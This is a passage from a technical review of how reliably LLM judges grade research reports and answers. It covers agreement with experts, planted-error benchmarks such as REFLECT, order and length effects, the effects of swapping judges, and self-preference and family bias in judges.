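*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges on the kind of report an investment bank might write about a listed company. Four deep research agents each wrote one report on each of eight companies. Eight financial experts graded the reports as poor, fair, good or excellent on comprehensiveness, coherence, quality of assumptions and analytical depth. At least two experts graded each report. In an early trial, grading one report took an expert tens of hours.

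GPT-5 agreed with the experts 80.0% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 53.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 31.2%. The choice of judge therefore seems to matter much more here than on ScholarQA-CS2. But GPT-5 and Gemini were much closer in their correlation with the experts' grades, at 0.67 and 0.61, so the percentages probably exaggerate the difference between them. Claude Sonnet 4 did badly on both measures, with a correlation of only 0.16.

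The 80% figure also calls for caution. Haque and colleagues chose GPT-5 as their judge because it did best on this small sample, so some of its lead may be luck. They don't report how often human graders agreed with each other, which would give a ceiling for comparison. The grades may have varied very little, too. In the main evaluation, GPT-5's average grade for comprehensiveness was between 2.00 and 2.09 out of 4 for all four agents, which suggests most reports were graded "fair". When nearly every report gets the same grade, two graders can agree often without noticing the same strengths and weaknesses.

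OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) covers a wider range of professional work. Experts in each occupation compared pieces of work without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them, taking more than an hour per comparison on average. OpenAI also trained an automated grader to make the same comparisons for 220 tasks. The grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. OpenAI describes the grader as faster and cheaper than expert grading, but also as experimental and limited. The five-point gap is small, but OpenAI trained this grader specifically to imitate these experts, an advantage most judges of reports don't have.

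### Near-human agreement on narrow questions

Judges do much better when they only have to choose a label. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested whether 16 language models would help with scientific misconduct, such as fabricating data. Two judges labelled the responses, mainly as refusal or compliance, and three people independently labelled a sample of 1,000.

Kappa between the judge and the human consensus was 0.857 for GPT-5.5 and 0.868 for Claude Opus 4.7. Between pairs of human annotators, it ranged from 0.852 to 0.894. The judges were therefore about as good as people at this task, but people rarely disagree on it because it is usually obvious whether a response helps with the request.

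In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, an LLM judge and physicians sorted an AI system's answers to patients' questions about surgery into four categories. The judge agreed with the physicians on 93.1% of answers, with a kappa of 0.852.

Agreement can also be high when a judge gives marks, if the task is well defined. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford et al., 2025) tested judges on clinical summaries, using a validated rubric designed for human raters. The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the human raters and took 22 seconds per evaluation. A summary is easier to check than a research report because everything it should contain is in the patient's records. To check a research report, the judge would also have to know what the writer model failed to find.

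Du and colleagues found over 90% agreement on whether a source supports a claim, another seemingly narrow question. Agreement was only 69% when Hwang and colleagues asked 15 researchers to check 80 claims from reports. The researchers could mark a claim as fully supported only if the sources supported every part of it. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher had rejected, so it was too lenient on about a quarter of all the claims.

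Some of these claims were hard to understand, especially those in Elicit's reports. Excluding Elicit's reports raised agreement to 75%. But a yes-or-no question isn't always narrow, because a claim can have several parts, and a source may support the main one but not a date or a qualification.

### Matching clinicians on average in Rwanda

A judge whose average marks match those of experts may still disagree with them about individual answers. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) compared how five LLM judges and six clinicians rated answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. Some answers came from language models and some from other clinicians. The raters gave a mark from 1 to 5 on each of 11 criteria, such as whether the answer omitted important information.

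Claude Opus 4.1 was the best judge and matched the clinicians on four of the 11 criteria. Google's medical model MedGemma matched them on three and Gemini 2.5 Pro on one. A judge matched the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected mark was within 0.2 points of theirs. This test compares only average marks.

Agreement on individual answers was low. The average kappa was 0.22 between a judge and a clinician, 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.53 between two judges. When Williams and colleagues ran the same judge again, it mostly gave the same marks, with an average kappa of 0.90. Random variation in the judges' output therefore explains little of their disagreement with the clinicians.

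Gemini was more lenient than the clinicians on eight criteria, and GPT-5 was harsher on eight. A panel that gave every judge equal weight matched the clinicians on only one criterion. The best panel matched them on five, but Williams and colleagues had optimized its weights for agreement with the clinicians, so using this method requires human ratings first.

All the judges failed on demographic bias, giving almost all of the roughly 3,000 answers a perfect mark even though the clinicians thought some had potential for bias. Most judges also agreed less with the clinicians on answers in Kinyarwanda than on those in English.

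The clinicians also tended to favor answers from other clinicians, more strongly than any judge favored answers from its own model family. Unless the clinicians' answers really were better, a judge that matched the human marks perfectly would have had the same bias.

The judges were far cheaper than the clinicians. Claude, the most expensive judge, cost about 12 cents per answer in Kinyarwanda, compared with $9.17 for a clinician. The clinicians' rate also appears in the earlier Rwandan study *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, which recruited six senior doctors with at least three years of clinical experience. A team could get 75 ratings from Claude for the price of one from a clinician. The extra ratings would reduce random error, but not a consistent tendency to be lenient or harsh.

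The rubric may partly explain the poor agreement. Williams and colleagues compare their results with those of OpenAI's HealthBench, in which GPT-4.1 reportedly matched human experts on all 34 criteria. HealthBench uses yes-or-no criteria that clinicians wrote for each case, such as whether an answer gives the right drug and dose. The Rwandan study applied the same general criteria to every answer and supplied no local clinical guidelines. Han and colleagues' result is consistent with this explanation, since their judges agreed with experts much more often when given expert guidance for each task.

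### Ranking systems and accepting single reports

Even a mediocre judge can rank systems well if its errors are random. Suppose one system writes better reports than another, and a judge has a 60% chance of picking the better system's report on any one question. If its errors are independent, it has a 97% chance of picking that system's report on more than half of 100 questions.

Testing on more questions doesn't correct errors that affect all of a system's reports. If a judge overrates Elicit's reports, it will probably still rank Elicit too high after 1,000 questions. It is therefore sensible to use a judge to rank systems that differ clearly in quality, and to have experts rank a sample of each system's reports to check for errors like the one with Elicit. The judge's ranking is much less trustworthy when two systems are close in quality. This is also true when it picks the best of several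 drafts, where its agreement with experts is probably closer to the 43% for the two best systems than to the 84% for the best and worst.

Accepting or rejecting a single report is harder to justify. An evaluator can't average out the judge's errors, and the studies of whole reports mostly measured which of two reports was better, not whether either was good enough. Whether a report passes also depends on how strict the judge is. In the Rwandan study, Gemini's odds of giving a high mark rather than a low one were 5.81 times the clinicians' odds, and GPT-5's were 0.33 times. If clinicians would give half of all answers a 4 or 5, and these ratios hold at a pass mark of 4, Gemini would pass about 85% of the answers and GPT-5 about 25%.

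An evaluator can correct for this by setting a separate pass mark for each judge, but only with enough human ratings to know where to set it. Even then, a judge might pass the right number of reports but not the same ones human raters would. Given a kappa of 0.22 on individual answers, human raters would probably fail many of the reports the judge passed.

A judge may still be useful for finding very weak reports, since it agreed with the experts on most comparisons between the best and worst systems. This works only if the judge can detect the weakness. A thin, poorly organized report will probably get a low score, but a thorough, well-written report with a serious factual error may not.

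The evidence supports more automation for narrow labels. If a judge agrees with people at a kappa of about 0.85, and those people agree equally well with each other, it can reasonably label thousands of responses while people check a sample. But this agreement has to be established separately for each label, because a judge that can reliably tell whether a response refuses a request may still be too lenient about whether a source supports a claim.

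## Errors that judges miss and scores that shift

A judge and an expert can prefer the same report for different reasons, and both can overlook the same invented figure, so their agreement doesn't show which faults the judge detects. To find out, researchers plant an error in one passage of a sound report and have the judge score both versions. If the score doesn't fall, the judge has missed the error or given it no weight. The researchers know which version is worse, so the test doesn't depend on anyone's preference between two very different reports.

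### One damaged passage

In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used this method to build a benchmark called REFLECT. Of its 472 pairs, 200 concern finished reports and the rest concern records of an agent's reasoning and searches.

For each pair, a language model received a passage from a report and the definition of one fault, then rewrote the passage to introduce that fault while keeping the text fluent. The rest of the report stayed the same. Filters removed edits that changed nothing substantive or left formatting traces. Two annotators with graduate-level training in language processing then checked that the damaged version contained the fault, that the original didn't, and that the edit had caused no other serious problem. They agreed with a kappa of 0.86. The originals may contain other errors, but these appear in both versions and so shouldn't affect which one scores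 higher.

| Fault | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete coverage | 28 | An explanation of how a finance model works shrinks to a brief summary |
| Topical drift | 30 | A passage on whether universities are ready for online teaching turns to the design of course software |
| Wrong citation | 26 | Two citation numbers change places |
| Missing evidence | 28 | A vague claim replaces a list of specific links between development goals |
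| Fabrication | 29 | "Selenate" becomes "selenite", a different compound |
| Poor expression | 30 | "A system admits" becomes "a system admit" |
| Incoherence | 29 | Two methods change places, so each is recommended for the wrong situation |

Fourteen judge models scored the two versions separately on several criteria. A judge succeeded on a pair only if its average score was strictly higher for the original. GPT-5.3-Codex did best, succeeding on 47.5% of pairs, followed by the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B with 46.5%. GPT-5.4 reached 38.0%, Claude Opus 4.7 35.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32.5%. With 200 pairs, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so these results don't reliably rank the top few models.

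Equal scores count as failures, even though a judge that ties the two versions hasn't preferred the damaged one. The 47.5% success rate therefore can't be compared directly with the 50% expected from a coin toss. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded on only 4.5% of pairs, far below what random scores would achieve, so it must have given both versions the same score almost every time.

The success rate can also make a judge look better than it is. Scores may vary slightly for reasons unrelated to the fault, and this variation will favour the original about half the time. Suppose a judge with a success rate of 47.5% gave equal scores on 30% of pairs. It would have scored the damaged version higher on the other 22.5%, and a similar number of its successes could be luck.

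Some failures are also reasonable. One wrong verb ending should hardly affect the score of a long report, and many human readers would give both versions the same mark. The comparison includes no human graders, so we don't know what a good result would be. But the judges missed serious faults too. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on only 51.8% of the pairs with wrong citations, missing evidence or fabrication, and on 43.3% of those with poor expression. These judges all date from May 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

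### Judging passage by passage

A fault in one passage may have little effect on a judge's impression of a long report. Wang, He and colleagues therefore had four judges score only the passage in question, again in both versions:

| Judge | Success with the whole report | Success with the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.0% | 55.3% |
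| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.5% | 56.9% |

The judges made these gains when they scored with a rubric. When they gave a single overall score instead, GPT-5.4 improved only from 32.0% to 34.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 12.5% to 23.2%. Criteria probably help a judge look for particular faults, but part of the difference may come from ties being less likely, since an average of several marks can take more values than one whole number.

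The test was also easier than real use, because the researchers had already found the damaged passage. An evaluator with a new report would have to score every passage without a sound version for comparison. Suppose a report has 40 passages, one with a serious fault. If a judge flags the faulty passage 55% of the time and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, it will raise about two false alarms per report, and only about one flag in five will point to the real fault. A person could still check the flagged passages much faster than the whole report, but the judge would miss the fault in 45% of such reports.

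Splitting up a report can also hide faults. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were better at detecting topical drift when they saw the whole text. A fluent passage about course software looks out of place only when the judge can see that the rest of the report is about something else.

A judge probably also needs the whole report to catch contradictions between distant passages. *ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) describes a report that divided Chinese households into social strata. It put 1%, 10%, 45% and 25% of households into four groups and 80 million households into a fifth. By the report's own figures, 80 million is another 25% of households, so the groups add up to 106%. Each figure looks plausible alone, and a judge would have to add them up to find the problem.

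People find such faults hard to judge too. When three trained annotators compared reports on eight aspects of logical quality, they agreed least about internal consistency. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.42 for consistency and between 0.68 and 0.78 for the other seven aspects.

REFLECT also grouped each original with four to seven damaged versions and counted a success only if the judge gave the original the highest score. Judges succeeded less often than they did with single pairs, though the drop was smaller for reports than for the records of an agent's work.

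Some decline is unavoidable. If a judge rated the original above any one damaged version 80% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would rate the original above all five in a group only 33% of the time. The decline should be smaller in practice because every comparison uses the same score for the original, which makes the errors related. Still, a judge that picks the best of several drafts can fail by overrating just one of them, so its success rate on pairs overstates how often it would pick correctly.

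### Missing links and extra words

A report can have accurate facts and correct citations but still not justify its conclusions. For example, Zhao and colleagues discuss a market report on machines that break open cells for laboratory work. It claimed that growth in the biomedical industry had raised demand for these machines, but didn't explain which kinds of laboratory work had grown or why they required more machines. The claim may be true, but a reader can't check the reasoning.

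Zhao and colleagues tested whether judges notice such gaps by sampling 300 reports and having Gemini 2.5 Pro alter them. Some altered versions had a defect in one aspect of the argument, such as a missing link between a claim and its support. Others kept the content but changed the presentation. Two annotators checked the altered versions, and each judge then compared each one with its original.

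The judges differed widely in how often they overlooked the defects. DeepSeek-V3 was the easiest to mislead on nearly every aspect, while GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-Max were much more reliable. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had particular trouble noticing missing links between claims and their support, and gaps between neighbouring sentences. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it supplied the missing steps itself and treated the argument as complete.

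This explanation is plausible, since a knowledgeable human reader can do the same without noticing, but the experiment didn't test it directly. Zhao and colleagues generalize it to reasoning modes in their abstract, which seems premature because GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro can also reason at length before they answer, and they overlooked fewer of these defects.

Extra length influenced the judges more consistently than any other change in presentation. They often preferred a longer version that repeated the same points in different words. Zhao and colleagues had trained one judge, LogicJudge, specifically to assess the logic of reports, and it resisted most of the other changes but was still vulnerable to added length. Their explanation is that a judge has little basis for choosing between two logically equivalent reports, and repetition can make an argument seem easier to follow.

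The preference for longer reports was a bias in this experiment, because the annotators had checked that the longer versions added nothing. In other cases it may not be, since a longer report may cover more of the question. More generally, text can be written to raise a judge's score without improving the report.

### When the judge disagrees with itself

The simplest test of stability is to run the same judge on the same report again. The judges in the Rwandan study did well on this test, even though they often disagreed with the clinicians.

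In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested whether a majority vote over several runs of the same judge improves accuracy. If a judge is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five votes is right 84% of the time. If it makes the same errors in every run, the majority is still right only 70% of the time.

The results were much closer to the second case. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of short answers in which the worse answer can look better, the correlation between the errors of repeated runs was 0.94 to 0.97 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax's models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. A formula that accounted for this correlation predicted the accuracy of such votes to within two percentage points.

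In pairwise judging, the order of the reports can also change the verdict. Yang and colleagues reversed the order of the LLMBar answers and found that the smallest Qwen3 judge changed its verdict on 32.0% of pairs, compared with 11.7% to 14.7% for the MiniMax judges. When a judge prefers a different answer after the reversal, one of its two verdicts must be wrong. Bias towards padded answers was also lower for MiniMax, at about 0.13, than for the smallest Qwen3 model, at 0.547. The more accurate judges were less biased on both tests, though they still showed some bias.

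These effects grow when the candidates are close in quality. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* with a test called Sage. Sage has 650 questions with six answers each, and a judge compares every pair of answers in both orders. In the easy version, models of very different ability wrote the six answers, while in the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six.

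| Judge | Inconsistent pairs, easy version | Inconsistent pairs, hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

A pair counts as inconsistent if the two verdicts differ, including when only one is a tie. The figures therefore combine the effect of order with random variation between runs. Feng and colleagues state in their abstract that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, which is accurate for Gemini but greatly understates GPT-5-Chat's inconsistency.

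Feng and colleagues gave the two orders to different people, so the human figures measure how often two people disagreed, not how often one person changed their mind. On the hard version, GPT-5-Chat contradicted itself more often than two people disagreed with each other.

Feng and colleagues also looked for circular preferences, where a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C and C to A. For each question, they counted the fewest verdicts, out of 30, that would have to change to make the ranking consistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts needed an average of 4.08 changes on the hard version. A quarter of the 15 pairs were inconsistent, and each of those needs at least one change, so they account for at least 3.75 of the 4.08. Circular preferences therefore seem to add little to the problem.

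Judges may be inconsistent partly because they apply different standards to different pairs. To test this, Feng and colleagues had a judge write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair. Inconsistent pairs became 16.1% less common. This supports their explanation, but more than four-fifths of the inconsistency remained.

Judging each answer alone avoids the effect of order but doesn't make the result more dependable. When Feng and colleagues compared the two methods on the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Pro's separate scores agreed with its pairwise verdicts only 32.5% of the time, and GPT-5-Chat's agreed 41.5% of the time. The choice of method can therefore decide which of two close candidates wins.

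The texts in Sage are much shorter than research reports, so the exact rates may not carry over, but the pattern probably holds for drafts of one report by the same writer model. An evaluator can have the judge compare the drafts in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a tie. The winner then doesn't depend on the order, but many comparisons remain undecided.

A judge can also pass all these tests and be consistently wrong. For example, a judge that called every pair a tie would never contradict itself. Inconsistency was still a useful warning sign among the 13 models that Feng and colleagues tested. Models that judged more pairs inconsistently also tended to make more errors on two benchmarks with known answers, with rank correlations of 0.80 and 0.89.

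### Replacing the judge

Developers regularly withdraw old models, so a long-running evaluation will eventually need a new judge. If the average score then rises from 6.8 to 7.3, the reports may have improved, or the new judge may be more lenient.

Yang and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed only the judge, using four Qwen3 models of increasing size and four successive MiniMax releases. They compared each model with the next one in its series on three sets of answer pairs, for 18 comparisons in total. Only two showed a statistically reliable gain in accuracy, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next one up. None of the newer MiniMax releases was reliably better or worse than the one before.

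The effect of a larger model also depended on the task. From the smallest to the largest Qwen3 model, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 67.8% on LLMBar but fell slightly, from 77.9% to 76.9%, on PandaLM, a broader set of answer pairs. An evaluator who tested the upgrade only on LLMBar would have expected a large improvement elsewhere too.

Most of these answers were short, but *ReportLogic* suggests that upgrades are just as unpredictable for reports. Zhao and colleagues had people compare reports on tasks from existing deep research benchmarks and on questions from Zhihu and Quora, two question-and-answer sites. They counted a judge as correct only if it chose the same winner as the people did, whichever report it saw first.

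| Judge | Research benchmarks (102 pairs) | Zhihu (1,170 pairs) | Quora (300 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.8% | 71.6% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.8% | 65.0% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.9% | 68.2% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.1% | 56.7% | 51.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.8% | 64.0% | 68.0% |

Claude improved with the newer version, but the GPT and Gemini judges got worse on all three sets. The research benchmarks have few pairs, so their figures are uncertain, and the one-point difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 on them isn't meaningful. On Zhihu, however, both declines are too large to be due to chance. The newer models may well be better at other tasks, including writing reports, without being better judges of this aspect of quality.

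The software around a judge can also change the results. In another of Yang and colleagues' experiments, two judges debated before giving a verdict, and accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points. But when the software couldn't interpret a judge's first reply, it recorded a vote for the first answer. It also didn't save the replies, so Yang and colleagues couldn't determine how much of the gain came from the debate and how much from these default votes. They treat the gain as only suggestive and recommend that evaluators save every reply.

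A score therefore depends on the judge, prompt and program that produced it. To compare reports from before and after a change in any of these, an evaluator should rescore a sample of the old reports with the new setup. This shows how far the scores have shifted, but not which setup is more accurate.

### Verdicts that don't follow from the criteria

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge's scores on separate criteria explain its overall verdict, as they are supposed to. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from chatbot users. For each question, a judge compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues converted all six results to scores from 1 to 5.

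They then looked for the formula that best predicted the overall score from the five criterion scores. They allowed each criterion a different weight and also tried formulas in which the criteria could interact. The share of the variation in overall scores that the best formula left unexplained was

$$1 - R^2 = \frac{\sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2}$$

where $o_i$ is the overall score in comparison $i$, $\hat{o}_i$ is the prediction from the criteria and $\bar{o}$ is the average overall score. A judge that always used the same weights would have an unexplained share close to zero. If its criterion scores had nothing to do with its verdicts, the share would be close to 100%.

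It was 26.2% for GPT-4o mini, 44.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 51.9% for QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, it was 70.8% with reasoning and up to 90.5% without. An evaluator would have learned almost nothing from DeepSeek-R1-32B's criterion scores about why it preferred one answer over another.

Some of the unexplained variation may not be incoherence. The judges had instructions to consider how much each criterion mattered for the subject, so correctness could reasonably count for more in a mathematics question than in a request for a poem, and a single formula for all questions can't fully capture that. The software also recorded "no preference" when it couldn't extract an answer, which may have weakened the relationship for judges that often didn't follow the required format. But a share of 90.5% seems too high for these reasons alone. The judges are also old by now,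 and newer ones may follow a rubric more closely.

Feuer and colleagues found that most pairs of criterion scores had a rank correlation above 0.93, averaged across the judges. If correctness and style rise and fall together this closely, five scores contain little more information than one. Good answers may be better in most respects, but a judge may also form a general impression and adjust every score to fit it. Zhao and colleagues found signs of such an adjustment in reports. When they damaged one aspect of an argument, Qwen3-Max often lowered its ratings of other aspects too, even though annotators had checked that these were intact.

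Many report benchmarks calculate the total from the criterion scores with a fixed formula, so the total can't contradict them. But the formula can't correct the scores when the judge confuses one criterion with another. Having the judge score each criterion in a separate request might help. When Feuer and colleagues tried this, the raw scores changed considerably, though the ranking of the models stayed much the same. Any pass mark would therefore have to be set again.

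## When a model grades its own work or a close relative's

The simplest measure of self-preference is how often a judge ranks its own model's answers above those of competitors. This measure can't show whether the judge is biased or its model's answers are really better.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer medical questions and then rank all the answers, including their own. GPT-5.6 Sol favored its own answers more than Claude Opus 5 did, relative to how the other seven judges ranked them. Sol ranked its answers above 89.5% of the competing ones, while the other judges ranked them above only 48%. Opus ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competition, but the other judges also ranked them above about 86%, so its ranking mostly matched theirs.

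### The same answer, different judges

Ansari and colleagues therefore keep the answer fixed and change the judge. Their measure, answer rank bias, is the average rank that an answer gets from the outside judges, minus the rank it gets from its own model:

$$D_{jq} = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kqj} - r_{jqj}$$

Here $J$ is the number of judges and $r_{kqj}$ is the rank that judge $k$ gives to model $j$'s answer to question $q$. Rank 1 is the best, so a positive value means the model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is +3. The quality of the answer affects both terms, so it cancels out.

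US physicians had submitted the 620 questions to the OpenEvidence platform. Two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen series answered every question. Each judge received the eight answers to a question in random order, without the models' names. It scored them on five criteria, including accuracy and completeness, and ranked them from best to worst without ties.

On average, judges ranked their own model's answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.18 to 1.26. The bias was positive for all eight:

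| Model | Average rank from itself | Average rank from the other judges | Answer rank bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

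The last column shows the published result, which includes a small adjustment for answer order. The average ranks follow from the published win rates and overall rankings.

The two OpenAI models have the largest bias. OpenAI's models are also the most common judges in medical AI benchmarks, according to a review that Ansari and colleagues cite.

Opus's bias looks moderate only because its answers had little room to move up. The other judges already ranked them about second, so Opus could raise them by only one place on average, and it did so almost every time. Sol could have raised its own answers by as much as 3.7 places.

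Random errors can also look like self-preference if a model's answers are weak. A Qwen judge that ranked answers at random would put its own in the middle on average, well above the seventh place they get from the other judges. Random errors have the opposite effect for a model with strong answers, so the two effects roughly cancel out in the overall average. Random errors may still explain some of the small bias in the Qwen models.

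The average of 1.22 slightly overstates how far a typical judge moves its own answer. If every judge moves its own answer up by $b$ places, the other seven drop by $b/7$ on average. Outside judges therefore rank each answer about $b/7$ places worse than a neutral panel would, and the measured bias is $b + b/7$. A measured bias of 1.22 corresponds to a move of about 1.07 places.

The measure shows that judges disagree with other judges about their own answers, but not which of them is right. Physicians hadn't finished reviewing the answers when the study appeared. Still, it seems unlikely that each of the eight models was better than the other seven at recognizing the merits of its own answers.

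Hiding the models' names made little difference. On 200 of the questions, the bias was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. Removing the five scoring criteria didn't reduce the bias either. It was 1.26 places on the 100 questions that Ansari and colleagues used for this test. When the models acted as doctors in 200 simulated consultations, the bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

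Raw scores can give the false impression that a model is biased against its own work. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower, on a scale of 0 to 5, than the other judges did, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of the competition. It presumably scored everyone's answers harshly.

### Judges from the same family

Choosing a different judge from the same developer may not solve the problem. In the medical study, judges ranked the two answers from their own family an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues note that this average includes each judge's verdict on its own answer, so they can't tell whether sibling models favour each other.

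If every judge counts equally, their two averages give a rough estimate of how much models favour a sibling's answers. If models favoured only their own answers, averaging each model's verdict with a neutral sibling's would give a family effect of about 0.6 places. The effect is 1.27, which means that models favour a sibling's answers by about 1.2 places, almost as much as the 1.4 places by which they favour their own.

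Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured family preference separately by never showing a judge its own output. They used four families of open-weight models from 2024: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared all six pairs of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. If a judge's verdict changed with the order, each answer got half a win.

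They then calculated each family's support from each judge, which is the share of its comparisons that it won. The natural way to look for bias is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families. The alternative is to compare it with the support that the same family gets from other judges:

| Family | Support from its own judge | Its judge's support for other families | Other judges' support for this family | Naive difference | Corrected lift |
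|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% | +16.0 | +7.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 48.6% | 45.9% | +5.7 | +8.4 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 48.6% | 50.9% | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 50.1% | 42.1% | −0.4 | +7.6 |

Qwen's and Yi's judges each gave their own family a win rate 7.6 points higher than the other judges did. The naive difference makes Qwen's judge look strongly biased and Yi's look neutral because it doesn't account for the quality of the answers. Qwen's answers were good enough that the other judges also gave them more than half of the wins, while Yi's weaker answers got only 42.1% from the other judges.

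The algebra shows why this happens. Awuni and colleagues write judge $j$'s support for family $c$ as

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

where $b_c$ is how good the family's answers are and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the judge's particular preference for that family. Every comparison has one win to share out, so both terms add up to zero across the four families. If a judge gives its own family $f$ an extra $b_f + \gamma_{ff}$, the other three lose a third of that each on average. The naive difference is therefore $\tfrac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$, which includes quality. Comparing different judges of the same family gives $\tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$, which doesn't.

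The average lift was 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4. It didn't shrink after controlling for the verdicts of two human annotators on the answers where they agreed. But its size depended on how the data were analysed, ranging from 3.9 to 23.1 points across 72 versions of the analysis.

Awuni and colleagues also compared a balanced panel of judges from all four families with panels in which one judge shared a family with one candidate. The winner changed in 18.5% of comparisons. They note that eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot leaderboard, were smaller than 6.7 points. The lift and the leaderboard gaps measure different things, but a lift of this size could plausibly change the order on such a leaderboard.

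### Checking against a reference verdict

Researchers can compare a judge's verdicts with ones they trust more, instead of with those of other judges. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) used people's votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two chatbots. For pairs that included the judge's own answer, they calculated how often the judge agreed with people who preferred that answer, then subtracted how often it agreed with people who preferred the competitor's.

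GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. The difference between these rates gives it a bias score of 0.52, the highest of the eight models. Three other models had negative scores, meaning they tended to underrate their own answers.

This measure still doesn't fully separate bias from quality. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of the comparisons behind these figures. Suppose a neutral judge couldn't tell which answers were better but knew that GPT-4 usually won, so it picked GPT-4 at random in 90% of cases. Its measured bias would be 0.90 − 0.10, or 0.80, even though it had no self-preference. To rule this out, researchers would need to run a different judge on the same pairs.

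*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes the win rate that a judge gives its own answers and subtracts the win rate that a gold standard gives them. The gold standard combines the verdicts of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 rather than human verdicts.

One of their results shows that a judge can score its own answers higher than another judge does without overrating them. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers 52.3% of the wins against Llama-3.1-70B, while Llama gave Qwen's answers only 50.0%. The gold standard gave them 54.5%, so Qwen, if anything, underrated its own answers.

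However, the gold standard may not be accurate enough to measure such a small difference. Chen and colleagues compared it with human verdicts on 100 pairs of answers from Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The two sets of verdicts gave the larger model similar win rates, 66% and 63%, but matched on only 74% of the pairs. An error of three points would be enough to reverse the conclusion about Qwen.

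Chen and colleagues also found much more self-preference in small models. It was 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, and 2.1 points for the version with 14 billion. Some of this may be poor judging. If a small model's answers should win only 8% of comparisons with a much larger model's, but the small model judges by guessing at random, it will pick its own answers 50% of the time and seem to overrate itself by 42 points.

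### Why judges favour familiar text

One early explanation for self-preference was that judges recognize their own work. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that LLM judges could recognize their own news summaries and favoured them. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, also found a link between self-preference and a judge's ability to identify its own output.

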